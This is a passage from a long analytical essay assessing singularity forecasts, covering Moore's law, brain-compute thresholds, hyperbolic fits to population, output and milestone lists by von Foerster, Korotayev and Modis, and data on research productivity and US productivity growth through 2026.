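Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the figure to every two years. The familiar figure of 18 months is the doubling time for the speed of chips, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*.

Engineers have forecast the end of this trend many times. Moravec describes a wave of articles in the mid-1970s, when chip features were approaching three micrometres, and another in 1996, when they were approaching a tenth of a micrometre. In the 1970s the engineers cited real problems, such as overheating and electrical interference, but the industry solved them and progress sped up. By the late 2010s many researchers again argued that physical limits had slowed the doubling of transistors. Slower gains in computing power per dollar are some evidence that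 they were right, although makers of specialised chips have kept improving performance in other ways.

The physicist Theodore Modis (2012) argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural growth process follows an S-curve, and that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger one with its own ceiling. From oil production, world population and Moore's law, he estimated that a trend has at most about 14-fold growth left when it begins to look explosive. He thought this was too little for any of Kurzweil's trends to produce a singularity by the middle of the century.

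Modis was right that exponential growth has to end, but he put the ceiling too low. Computing power per dollar grew about 21-fold in the eleven years to 2023, even at the slower of Epoch AI's two rates. An S-curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate from early measurements, so sceptics cannot use them to predict when growth will end, but believers cannot assume that the end is far away either.

Moore's law also lasted partly because companies organised themselves around it. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, described it as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil quoted this in 2001 to argue that there was a deeper cause. Moravec, like Isaac, said that the pace became "an industry given", and that companies that fell behind it lost business. From the 1990s until 2016, chip makers published shared roadmaps of the improvements each new generation of chips would need.

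This kind of planning makes a trend more dependable in the short run, because thousands of engineers are working to meet the target. But the trend then depends on whether companies can still afford the next target, which a curve through past prices does not show.

### What a different estimate does to the date

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that even errors of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move his dates by "a relatively small number of years". This is true if computing power doubles quickly. Moravec's 1974 estimate and Kurzweil's 2005 estimate differ by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If computing power doubles every year, that difference moves the date by 13 years. If it doubles every 18 months, the date moves by 20 years, and if it doubles every 30 months, the rate Epoch AI found for GPUs in general, the date moves by 33.

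The effect is greater for 2045 because the threshold is much further away. If $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023 and the figure doubles every sixteen months, it reaches 10²⁶ in about 2076. Using Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's computing power brings the date forward to about 2067. If the goal is also reduced from a billion times all human intelligence to the millionfold expansion of intelligence he now describes, the date becomes 2053.

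Better software could make up the difference. Kurzweil says that gains from hardware and software multiply each other. If software improved as fast as hardware, their combined effect would double every eight months and reach his original threshold in about 2049. His date of 2045 remains possible, but it now depends on gains in software, which his calculation did not measure.

### Steady work and insight

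The assumption that intelligence follows hardware is the least secure part of the method. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes between "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and insight, which requires a new idea. People can often predict grind fairly well. Moore's law is the paper's extreme example, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a regular curve. Even video games, which involve much creative work, usually come out reasonably close to their planned dates.

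The timing of an insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The arrival of AI is even harder to predict, because nobody knows which ideas it still needs, whereas mathematicians know what they have to prove. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that a "Moore's law hence AI" forecast is valid only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights, and they found that forecasters often hadn't shown this.

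The Riemann hypothesis, still open when they wrote, was settled in November 2026 by a proof found with AI. This supports their claim that such dates are unpredictable, since no one could have worked out the year from a curve of computing prices. But it weakens the contrast between grind and insight, because people improved AI partly by adding computing power, and it has now helped to produce the kind of insight they had in mind. Some of the ideas that AI still needs may come from AI itself. That possibility doesn't make the older forecasts sound, though, because people had to find the ideas behind today's systems before those systems could help.

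Moravec had argued about this with his adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly estimated at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec replied that AI researchers had hardly had a chance to test that view. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but researchers bought smaller and cheaper machines as their budgets shrank. The power available to a typical AI program therefore stayed at about a million instructions per second, roughly that of an insect's brain on Moravec's scale.

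Supercomputers provide a test of how soon human-level AI follows once computers match the brain's estimated power. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the fastest already performed 10¹⁴ calculations per second, Moravec's figure for the brain, but human-level AI did not follow for at least two decades. Moravec had allowed for some delay. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines this powerful to start rivaling human intelligence in 2050, about twenty years after they reached homes.

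### The believers' reply from deep learning

Believers can point out that AI did eventually advance much as Moravec described. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, trains networks of simple units on many examples instead of using rules that programmers write by hand. Its results improved greatly as researchers used more computing power. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence*, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing ...", and he was closer to the truth on this question than McCarthy.

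He was also right about several details. In 1998 he noted that programs for reading printed text had relied on hand-built detectors when computers ran at 10 million instructions per second, but had begun to learn from examples once computers passed 100 million. He expected large computers at a factory to train programs under human supervision, and the makers then to copy the results into many smaller machines. Companies now develop and distribute AI models in a similar way. Kurzweil expected computers to be able to read by the 2010s and then to work through all the world's literature, which resembles the training of large language models.

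Kurzweil can also use deep learning to answer Armstrong and Sotala. In his 2024 book, he describes the main advantage of neural networks as the ability to solve problems without understanding them. If so, researchers did not have to understand the brain before they could build something that rivals it. But he arrived at 2029 by a different argument, in which models of the brain would supply the software. His date may still turn out to be right, but even then those models will have contributed little.

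Deep learning also undermines the $1,000 threshold. Moravec assumed that nobody would devote an expensive supercomputer to imitating one person. AI companies have since spent far more than $20 million on training a single model, because they can then run many copies of it and serve millions of customers. The computing power used for the best AI has therefore grown with companies' budgets as well as with falling prices, and much faster than computing power per dollar.

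The brain's speed is an uncertain target because Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates cover only the computing needed to run a mind. An AI developer must first pay for the computing needed to train one. Training could take years on a machine as fast as a brain, or a few weeks on thousands of such machines working together.

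## Dates worked out from curves fitted to long history

Records of computing power go back little more than a century. Other forecasters use much longer records, such as human population, world economic output, or the turning points of evolution and history since life began. They fit a curve to the record, often a hyperbolic one, and take the year in which the curve reaches infinity as their date.

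### How a growth law produces a date

If a quantity N grows according to dN/dt = aN^(1+k), where a is a positive constant, its percentage growth rate is aN^k. The growth is therefore exponential if k is zero and hyperbolic if k is above zero.

Dividing both sides by N^(1+k) and integrating gives 1/N^k = 1/N₀^k − akt, where N₀ is the starting value of N. The right-hand side falls at a constant rate and reaches zero when t = 1/(akN₀^k). N is then infinite, because 1/N^k is zero.

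The growth rate at the start, g, equals aN₀^k, so the time left is 1/(kg). Something that grows by 2% a year has 50 years left if k is 1, and 100 years left if k is 0.5. As k shrinks toward zero, the date moves later without limit. A forecaster needs only the current growth rate, which is fairly easy to measure, and k, which has to come from history because it describes how the growth rate changed as the quantity grew. The forecaster also has to assume that k will stay the same until the end.

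### A doomsday on Friday the thirteenth

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, applied this law to the human population in *Doomsday* (1960). Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, producing a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles well. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they communicate. Creatures that can't coordinate compete for food, but people can form coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at keeping its members alive, and so grow faster.

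They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found that the best-fitting constants gave N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where t is the calendar year. In the notation used above, k is about 1.01. The formula typically came within about 7% of the estimates. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

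The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November. The population researcher Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the predicted range runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted people to control their numbers. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would require cutting the birth rate by about half.

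Their published constants give these figures for the start of each year:

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% |

The forecast did well for about three decades. The population ran ahead of it, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the formula's figure in the mid-1990s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the change at about 1993, while the abstract of a 2010 talk, published by the Canadian Mathematical Society, has the population still ahead in 1994. The formula gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, almost exactly the actual population, so the two accounts hardly differ.

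The forecast failed because the population growth rate stopped rising. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. The margin of error doesn't explain the miss, since moving doomsday to the middle of 2032 without changing the other constants still gives about 25 billion people in 2025.

According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is roughly the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues asked for. It fell without a peoplo-stat. Modis credits rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have children, and points out that China, the one country with nationwide legal limits, had only about a fifth of the world's people. This undermines the reasoning behind the formula as well as its date, because von Foerster expected better technology and communication to make populations grow faster,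 but people who had both chose smaller families. Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) puts the population at about 8.3 billion on the predicted doomsday and cites a United Nations forecast that it will peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

*Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) also casts doubt on how long the law had held. Using population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko found that growth was exponential at first, gradually became faster than exponential, and was hyperbolic only from about 1700. Extending the hyperbolic part gives an infinite population in 2030. If Yakovenko is right, one formula came close to 24 estimates over two thousand years even though no single law governed the whole period.

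### World output and growth modes

Economists have a reason to expect roughly hyperbolic growth in the distant past. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history extra output fed more people, so each round of growth made the next one faster. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, notes that the economist Michael Kremer traced this pattern in population back a million years, and that hyperbolic curves fitted to world output reach infinity in 2005.

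In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a version of the growth law to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. He added random shocks to the equation, which produced a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. He took the infinity as a sign that the model left something out, such as limits on natural resources. Growth in recent decades was also slower than the model predicted.

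Falling birth rates can explain the shortfall, because the loop broke once richer countries stopped turning extra output into extra people. Output could grow hyperbolically again if something else replaced the missing people, and forecasters now apply the same equation to AI systems that do AI research.

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson fitted the same long record with a sequence of exponential growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) instead of one constantly steepening curve. Within each mode, the economy doubled at a roughly steady pace. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before it, and output rose by a factor of a few hundred before the next mode began. Hanson concluded that a new mode might begin within the next century, and that output might then double in days instead of years.

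This method gives a rough range of dates and doesn't predict infinite growth. Its evidence is very thin, as Hanson acknowledged, because the size and timing of the next jump are estimated from only two earlier transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. But the fit is a useful warning for anyone who fits a hyperbola to the same data. A few exponentials joined end to end can look much like one smooth hyperbola, and they give no reason to single out 2026 or 2047.

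### The countdown to the singularity

*The Singularity Is Near* contains Kurzweil's graph "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a major event, such as the first multicellular life or the invention of writing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present.

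In one version of the graph, Kurzweil used milestones from Modis, a critic of the singularity idea, but left out the Big Bang. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) collected 302 dates from 13 lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a list by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis merged them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

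Korotayev derived the date 2029 from this graph. He calculated the rate of events by dividing one by the number of years to the next event, and found that the best-fitting curve was 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the year. The formula gives about one major event per thousand years in the year 29, when 2,000 years remain, and about one per century in 1829, when 200 remain, and it reaches infinity in 2029.

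Kurzweil calls this kind of acceleration exponential. Korotayev showed that the curve is hyperbolic, of the 1/x type that Kurzweil used in the same book to explain the word "singularity". Kurzweil had apparently not noticed that the graph implied a date of 2029, 16 years earlier than his 2045.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a separate list of 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work, and Korotayev found no source that both had used for their original lists. The entries also often differ, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Yet the best curve for Panov's list, which reached infinity in 2027, was almost the same as the one for Modis's. Both curves accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the rates.

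Korotayev does not expect a singularity in either year. Population growth began to slow a few decades before von Foerster's date, and Korotayev thinks the same has happened to the rate of major events. On this reading, the year in the formula is roughly the midpoint of an S-curve, after which change slows over the long term.

### Why the dates fall close together

Curves fitted to three different records give dates of 2027, 2027 and 2029. Korotayev thinks a common law underlies all three, but attributes the close match in years largely to coincidence. The match is also less impressive as evidence when compared with the other fits of this kind.

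| Record | Who fitted the curve | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's events | Panov, in Korotayev | 2004 |
| World output | Earlier fits, in Korotayev | 2005 |
| Population, 24 estimates | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026 |
| Panov's events | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Modis's milestones | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Population since about 1700 | Yakovenko | 2030 |
| World output since 10,000 BCE | Roodman | 2047 (median) |

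The dates span more than four decades, and Panov's method gave a date 23 years earlier than Korotayev's from the same events. Yet all the dates fall within about a generation of the present, which needs explaining.

Ancient events have almost no influence on the predicted year, because moving the singularity by a century changes its distance from the origin of life by only one part in 40 million. The last few entries on a list decide the date. The final gap on Panov's list is the 41 years from 1950 to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. If the exponent in Korotayev's formula for this list is rounded to 1, each gap equals the time from its start to the singularity divided by 1.886. The time left in 1950 was therefore 41 × 1.886, or 77 years, which gives 2027 using only the last gap and this constant. If Panov had left out the collapse, the last gap would have been the 115 years from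 about 1835 to 1950, and the same constant would have given 2052.

Any list that ends around 2000 with gaps of a few decades will therefore give a date in the first half of this century. The population formula has a similar property. The world's population was growing by 1.5% to 2% a year in the mid-twentieth century, which, with k close to 1, puts the singularity 50 to 67 years away. Counting from 1960, that gives a date between 2010 and 2027.

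The records also overlap in what they measure. If larger populations produce more inventions, population growth and invention should speed up together. The agreement between the records would then be real, but it would count as one piece of evidence instead of three. And when population growth slowed, the other curves would have lost one of the causes of their rise.

### Who chose the milestones

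Unlike census counts, milestones are chosen by whoever makes the list, and people remember recent events best. In 2012 Modis described a woman who said that Facebook belonged on the list because it was "just as important as the Internet". He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would have heard of Facebook in a thousand years. If events fade from memory over time, any list will show milestones becoming more frequent near the time it was made. A list made in 1950 would have seemed to lead up to the 1950s. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) recalls that the editor of the 2012 book objected vehemently to the Facebook passage.

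Modis answers that people remember events of the very highest importance, and that the fits depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, too short a time for anything of that rank to have been forgotten. This deals fairly well with the problem of forgotten events, but less convincingly with how events are chosen, because too little time has passed to tell whether recent events belong on the list. Of the other 12 lists Modis used in 2002, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, so Modis added a thirteenth to fill the gap, and the entries that matter most for the date therefore came largely from one person's judgement.

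Another weakness of the countdown graph is that it would look much the same for many lists of events. If an event happened a thousand years ago and the next one has also happened, the gap between them can't be longer than a thousand years. No point can therefore lie above the diagonal where the gap equals the event's age. A list that runs from the Milky Way to the telephone must also have very long gaps between its early entries. On logarithmic scales, these two constraints are enough to pull the points toward a straight line.

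If someone placed 27 events between ten billion years ago and 1995 so that each gap took up the same share of the time left until 2029, that share would be 53%. In Korotayev's formula for Modis's list, it is 49%. The constant in the formula thus comes mostly from how many events the list has and how long a period it covers.

Modis's way of merging the lists pushed the result in the same direction. He sorted the 302 dates into time buckets that grew wider toward the past, and chose their widths so that each bucket held one cluster of events. This practically guaranteed that the final milestones would be spread along a logarithmic timeline. Sagan's calendar, which squeezes the history of the universe into one year, has a similar fault. Modis noticed that for some periods Sagan seemed to find something to report for each month or each second.

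This doesn't mean the acceleration was imaginary, since nobody could list as many events per century for the Old Stone Age as for the past five centuries. But a list of this kind can't show that the acceleration followed an exact law, and it is a poor way to find out whether change is still speeding up. Statistics such as productivity are better for that, because nobody has to decide which years were memorable.

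A close fit doesn't prove that a curve is the right one, either. Modis points out that two straight lines, one nearly vertical and one nearly flat, are perfectly correlated, although neither describes the other well. When data span nine or ten powers of ten, almost any curve with the right general slope will account for most of the variation. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust von Foerster's constants, and shows that a doomsday in about 2100, with a slightly different exponent, also fits the population data reasonably well. Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, and began to take the lists seriously only after seeing how well the curves fitted. But the way people make such lists can produce a good fit by itself, so the fit shouldn't have removed his doubts.

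### Modis's S-curve

Modis uses the same milestones to reach the opposite conclusion, that change is about to slow down. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds to the world multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is one divided by the gap that follows it, so shorter gaps mean larger additions.

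Modis then plotted these additions by milestone number, from 1 to 28, rather than by date, and fitted two curves. In the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. In the logistic version, total complexity follows an S-curve, so the additions rise to a peak at about 1990 and then shrink symmetrically.

The two curves are almost identical over the past but completely different in the future. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives the years in which each curve places the next five milestones.

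| Milestone after the internet | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The first curve is another hyperbola in calendar time, although Modis calls it exponential. In the 2002 fit, the gaps after 1995 are 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3.0 years and so on, each 47% as long as the one before. Infinitely many of these gaps add up to only 25 years, so the curve has a singularity in about 2020.

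Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reported that none of the milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared, and that nothing in 25 years compared with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. A believer could object that Modis decided what counted, and could propose the smartphone or gene editing. The definition of a milestone is too loose to settle that argument. But the curve fails whichever events are chosen, because by about 2020 it requires milestones of that importance to arrive only days apart.

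Korotayev's fit to the same list is also somewhat doubtful. Counted forward from 1995 using the gaps his formula gives, the four missing milestones fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. To defend the formula, someone would have to name four events since 1995 that each rank with the Industrial Revolution.

The failure of the exponential curve does not show that the logistic one is right. Modis's statistical test in 2002 weakly favored the logistic curve, giving it a confidence level of 70% and the exponential 30%. The two curves differed noticeably only at the most recent point. Modis also justifies the bell shape by an analogy with stirring cream into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before and after stirring but complicated in between, so its complexity rises and then falls. This pattern holds for a closed system settling into a uniform state, but human society takes in energy from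 outside and is not obviously settling into such a state.

### How Modis's forecasts have done

Modis has used S-curves to forecast many things, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In one of the best, he used data up to 1988, when others were predicting catastrophe, to forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of US deaths in the 1990s. The later figures followed the curve closely until better drugs brought AIDS deaths down.

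The forecasts for the internet did much worse. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the boom over when 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of everyone else were online. By 2012 Modis thought the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72%. Modis expected the European Union not to rise much above 67%, and the rest of the world, including Japan and South Korea, to climb from 18% to 33% in ten years and pause there.

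The American ceiling was out of date almost immediately. According to Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014), which uses data from the International Telecommunication Union, 81% of Americans were online in 2012. About half the world was still unconnected in 2020, according to a column that year in Communications of the ACM. The United States and the European Union have roughly a tenth of the world's people, so even if all of them were online, about 44% of everyone else must have been too, well above 33%.

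Modis had allowed for a second wave of growth in poorer countries, but only after about a decade of slow progress. He was right that growth would follow an S-curve and level off, but he put the ceiling far too low. *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026), from APNIC, the body that hands out internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, describes adoption as an S-curve that has probably reached saturation in much of the network.

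Transistor counts also passed the ceiling Modis predicted. In the 2012 chapter, Modis expected the number on a microprocessor to double at most three more times, reaching its ceiling by the late 2020s. The newest chip on Modis's graph, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, so three doublings would give about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. That is an 18-fold rise in nine years, or about one doubling every two years, the pace Moore predicted in 1975. The comparison somewhat overstates the growth because the M1 Max combines graphics and other functions with the main processor.

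Modis's work on population shows why ceilings are easy to get wrong. A logistic curve fitted to figures since 1950 gives about 9 billion people in 2040 and then levels off. In 2012 Modis also fitted one to the period since the time of Christ, using one figure for every 50 years. That curve had a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in 2700. Modis gave a margin of error of up to 75%, but even the bottom of that range is more than 40 times the United Nations' forecast peak.

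AI is the hardest test for Modis. The logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033, and Modis had suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields. In the 2025 paper, Modis accepted AI as a milestone of the same rank as the internet and dated it to 2023. That was 28 years after the internet, compared with 38 years predicted by the logistic curve and 13 by the exponential. The logistic curve came closer, but its date was ten years too late, an error in the direction that believers in acceleration would have expected.

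Modis kept the theory but refitted the curve to 14 milestones in human history, starting with the domestication of fire. The list drew on 128 suggested events, 25 of them from ChatGPT. The new curve puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052 and the one after it between 2085 and 2092. The first of these may be a combination of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

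In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) repeats the forecast of about 2050 but more cautiously, leaving open whether acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. Modis describes the milestones as a rough guide rather than a precise measure. The milestone for 2023 is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

The last three gaps on the new list are 46, 46 and 28 years. The gaps were still getting shorter when AI arrived, and the slowdown that Modis forecasts is entirely in the future. The amount of complexity that AI added is also a forecast, because by Modis's definition nobody can calculate it until the next milestone. The curve fitted in 2002 peaked at about 1990, just before the internet, which was then the latest milestone on the list. The curve fitted in 2025 also peaked just before the latest milestone, which by then was AI.

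## Whether innovation and growth have in fact sped up

Other researchers have tested whether change is still speeding up by using larger counts or official statistics, such as patents, crop yields, transistors, citations and output per hour of work, instead of short lists of milestones. Most found steady or slowing growth up to the early 2020s. Progress in mathematics sped up enormously in 2026, but growth in total economic output had not visibly sped up by the middle of the year.

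### Innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, made the best-known case that innovation is slowing down. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and fell during the twentieth century. Huebner fitted a bell-shaped curve to the rates to estimate how much technology will ever be worth developing. He estimated that humanity had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

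The peak in 1873 comes from dividing by population. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but the population had grown by a larger proportion. The population rose 3.8-fold between 1900 and 2000, so even if the rate per person had halved, the number of innovations per year would have nearly doubled. Accelerating change is a claim about the total, because people everywhere can use an invention. Huebner's count suggests that each innovation took more people, but the number of innovations could still have grown.

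Much of the population growth was also in poor countries that did little research. To allow for this, Huebner counted patents granted to US residents per head of the US population, and found a peak in 1916. Reason's *Creative Accounting* notes that this rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. It kept rising after that, and US Patent and Trademark Office figures show about 167,000 patents for US residents in 2019, or roughly 500 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at the earlier peak. Patent offices can become more lenient, so this doesn't prove that Americans had become more inventive, but the patent record no longer looks like a bell curve that peaked in 1916.

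Reason also called the list of events subjective. The book that Huebner used counts 37 events involving space shuttle missions, for example. Huebner had already argued that removing minor improvements would make the decline steeper, since recent entries include more of them. That may be true, but deciding which entries are minor is also subjective.

A review a MetaFilter user posted, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), suggested that innovation might level off because people with higher incomes have fewer unmet needs. Huebner suggested instead that people were reaching the limits of the human brain. In that case, he wrote, AI was one of the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again. His curve would then show what people can do without such help, but not how fast technology would advance with it.

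### The rising cost of each improvement

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the effort behind each improvement more directly. They started from the equation that the growth rate equals research productivity times the number of researchers, so if research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth every year. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

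They found that research productivity had fallen almost everywhere they looked. The crop figures in this table cover research on improving seeds.

| What improved | Period | Increase in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971 to 2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
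| Cotton yields | 1969 to 2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969 to 2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930s to 2014 | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The chip figures show that Moore's law kept going because research effort grew. Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years, or about 21 times over the period. Since research effort rose 18-fold, each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. If chip makers had kept their research at a constant level, each doubling would have taken 14% longer than the one before, and the sixth would have taken nearly four years.

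The estimated fall in research productivity for chips ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending counts as chip research. If the data left out more research in the early years than in later ones, they would exaggerate the increase in research. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including companies that are no longer well known, and Intel accounts for only 0.4% of their estimate for 1971. The one exception in the crop results is cotton, whose research productivity rose slightly when they also counted research on protecting crops from pests and weeds.

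Another objection, similar to Kurzweil's argument about computer hardware, is that each technology may run into diminishing returns while people keep inventing new ones. Steam power gave way to electricity, and electricity made computers possible. But US productivity growth was only a little over half as fast as in the 1930s, with 23 times as much research. This partly answers the objection, because productivity growth across the whole economy includes the gains from new technologies.

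Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A global decline in research productivity?*, applied the same method to companies in China and Germany and found declines there too.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. By this definition, innovation in computer chips became harder, because each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took increasing research effort. Innovation appears to have accelerated rapidly if one counts transistors instead. The number on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher added far more transistors per year at the end than at the beginning.

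The effort needed for each doubling is the more useful measure for forecasts. Kurzweil's model makes no allowance for improvements becoming harder to find, but the chip data suggest that it should make a large one. They also suggest that a trend can look smooth while the effort needed to sustain it multiplies.

### Whether research has become less disruptive

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) examined whether new research replaces older work or adds to it. It analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using a score from −1 to 1 based on later citations. If later papers cite a paper but none of the older work it cited, it has replaced that work, and its score rises. If they cite both, it has added to the older work, and its score falls.

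If six later papers cite only a given paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only the references, the paper's score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. In every broad field, the average score fell steeply for papers from 1945 to 2010 and for patents from 1980 to 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. Like Huebner's count, the average can therefore fall even when the number of breakthroughs holds steady.

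Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that the reported decline came from a fall over time in the share of papers recorded as having no references. If a database lists no references for a paper, later citations of those references can't be counted, so the paper gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Most of these papers did have references. A plotting error had left them out of the graphs of the scores, although they remained in the analysis.

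Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the scores still fell significantly when they excluded the entries, and that their critics' own statistical model showed a decline. They also said the critics' dataset had almost three times as many papers without references as theirs. The missing references are a serious flaw that makes the reported size of the original decline unreliable. Researchers still dispute whether a smaller decline remains, so the original study adds little to the case for a slowdown.

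### Productivity up to 2026

If technology were transforming the economy at an ever-increasing rate, output per hour of work should grow faster and faster. In the United States, it grew by about 2.8% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, 1.5% from then until 1995, 3% over the next decade, and 1.5% from 2005 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In Western Europe and Japan, it grew faster than in the United States after the Second World War, while they were catching up, but has mostly grown more slowly since the mid-1990s.

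These are ups and downs around a fairly steady rate, during a period when computing became vastly cheaper. Kurzweil acknowledged the problem in his 2024 book, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes as saying that productivity growth, as economists traditionally measure it, "has actually slowed since the internet revolution in the 1990s".

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, argued that the expected acceleration in productivity had begun, pointing to a doubling of US productivity growth in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He thinks new technologies follow a J-curve, in which measured productivity falls at first because companies spend time and money reorganising their work, then rises in a "harvest phase" when the changes bring results.

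Even if he is right, productivity growth would double from about 1.5% to 3%, a rate the United States already reached in the decade after 1995. The increase may also have other causes. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the recent figures with earlier booms. In the late 1990s, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the 2009 financial crisis, productivity rose mainly because employers cut working hours faster than output fell. CSIS concludes that recent growth looks more like the growth after 2009.

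People also used AI in too little of their work for it to explain a large increase. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that US workers used generative AI in 4.1% of their working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. If it made people 50% more productive during those hours, total output would be less than 3% higher than without it, and most of that gain would have come before 2025. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures describe 2025 better than late 2026.

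### Tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, about ten times the usual American rate. An economy could be approaching that point before its growth rate jumps, so he looked for earlier signs.

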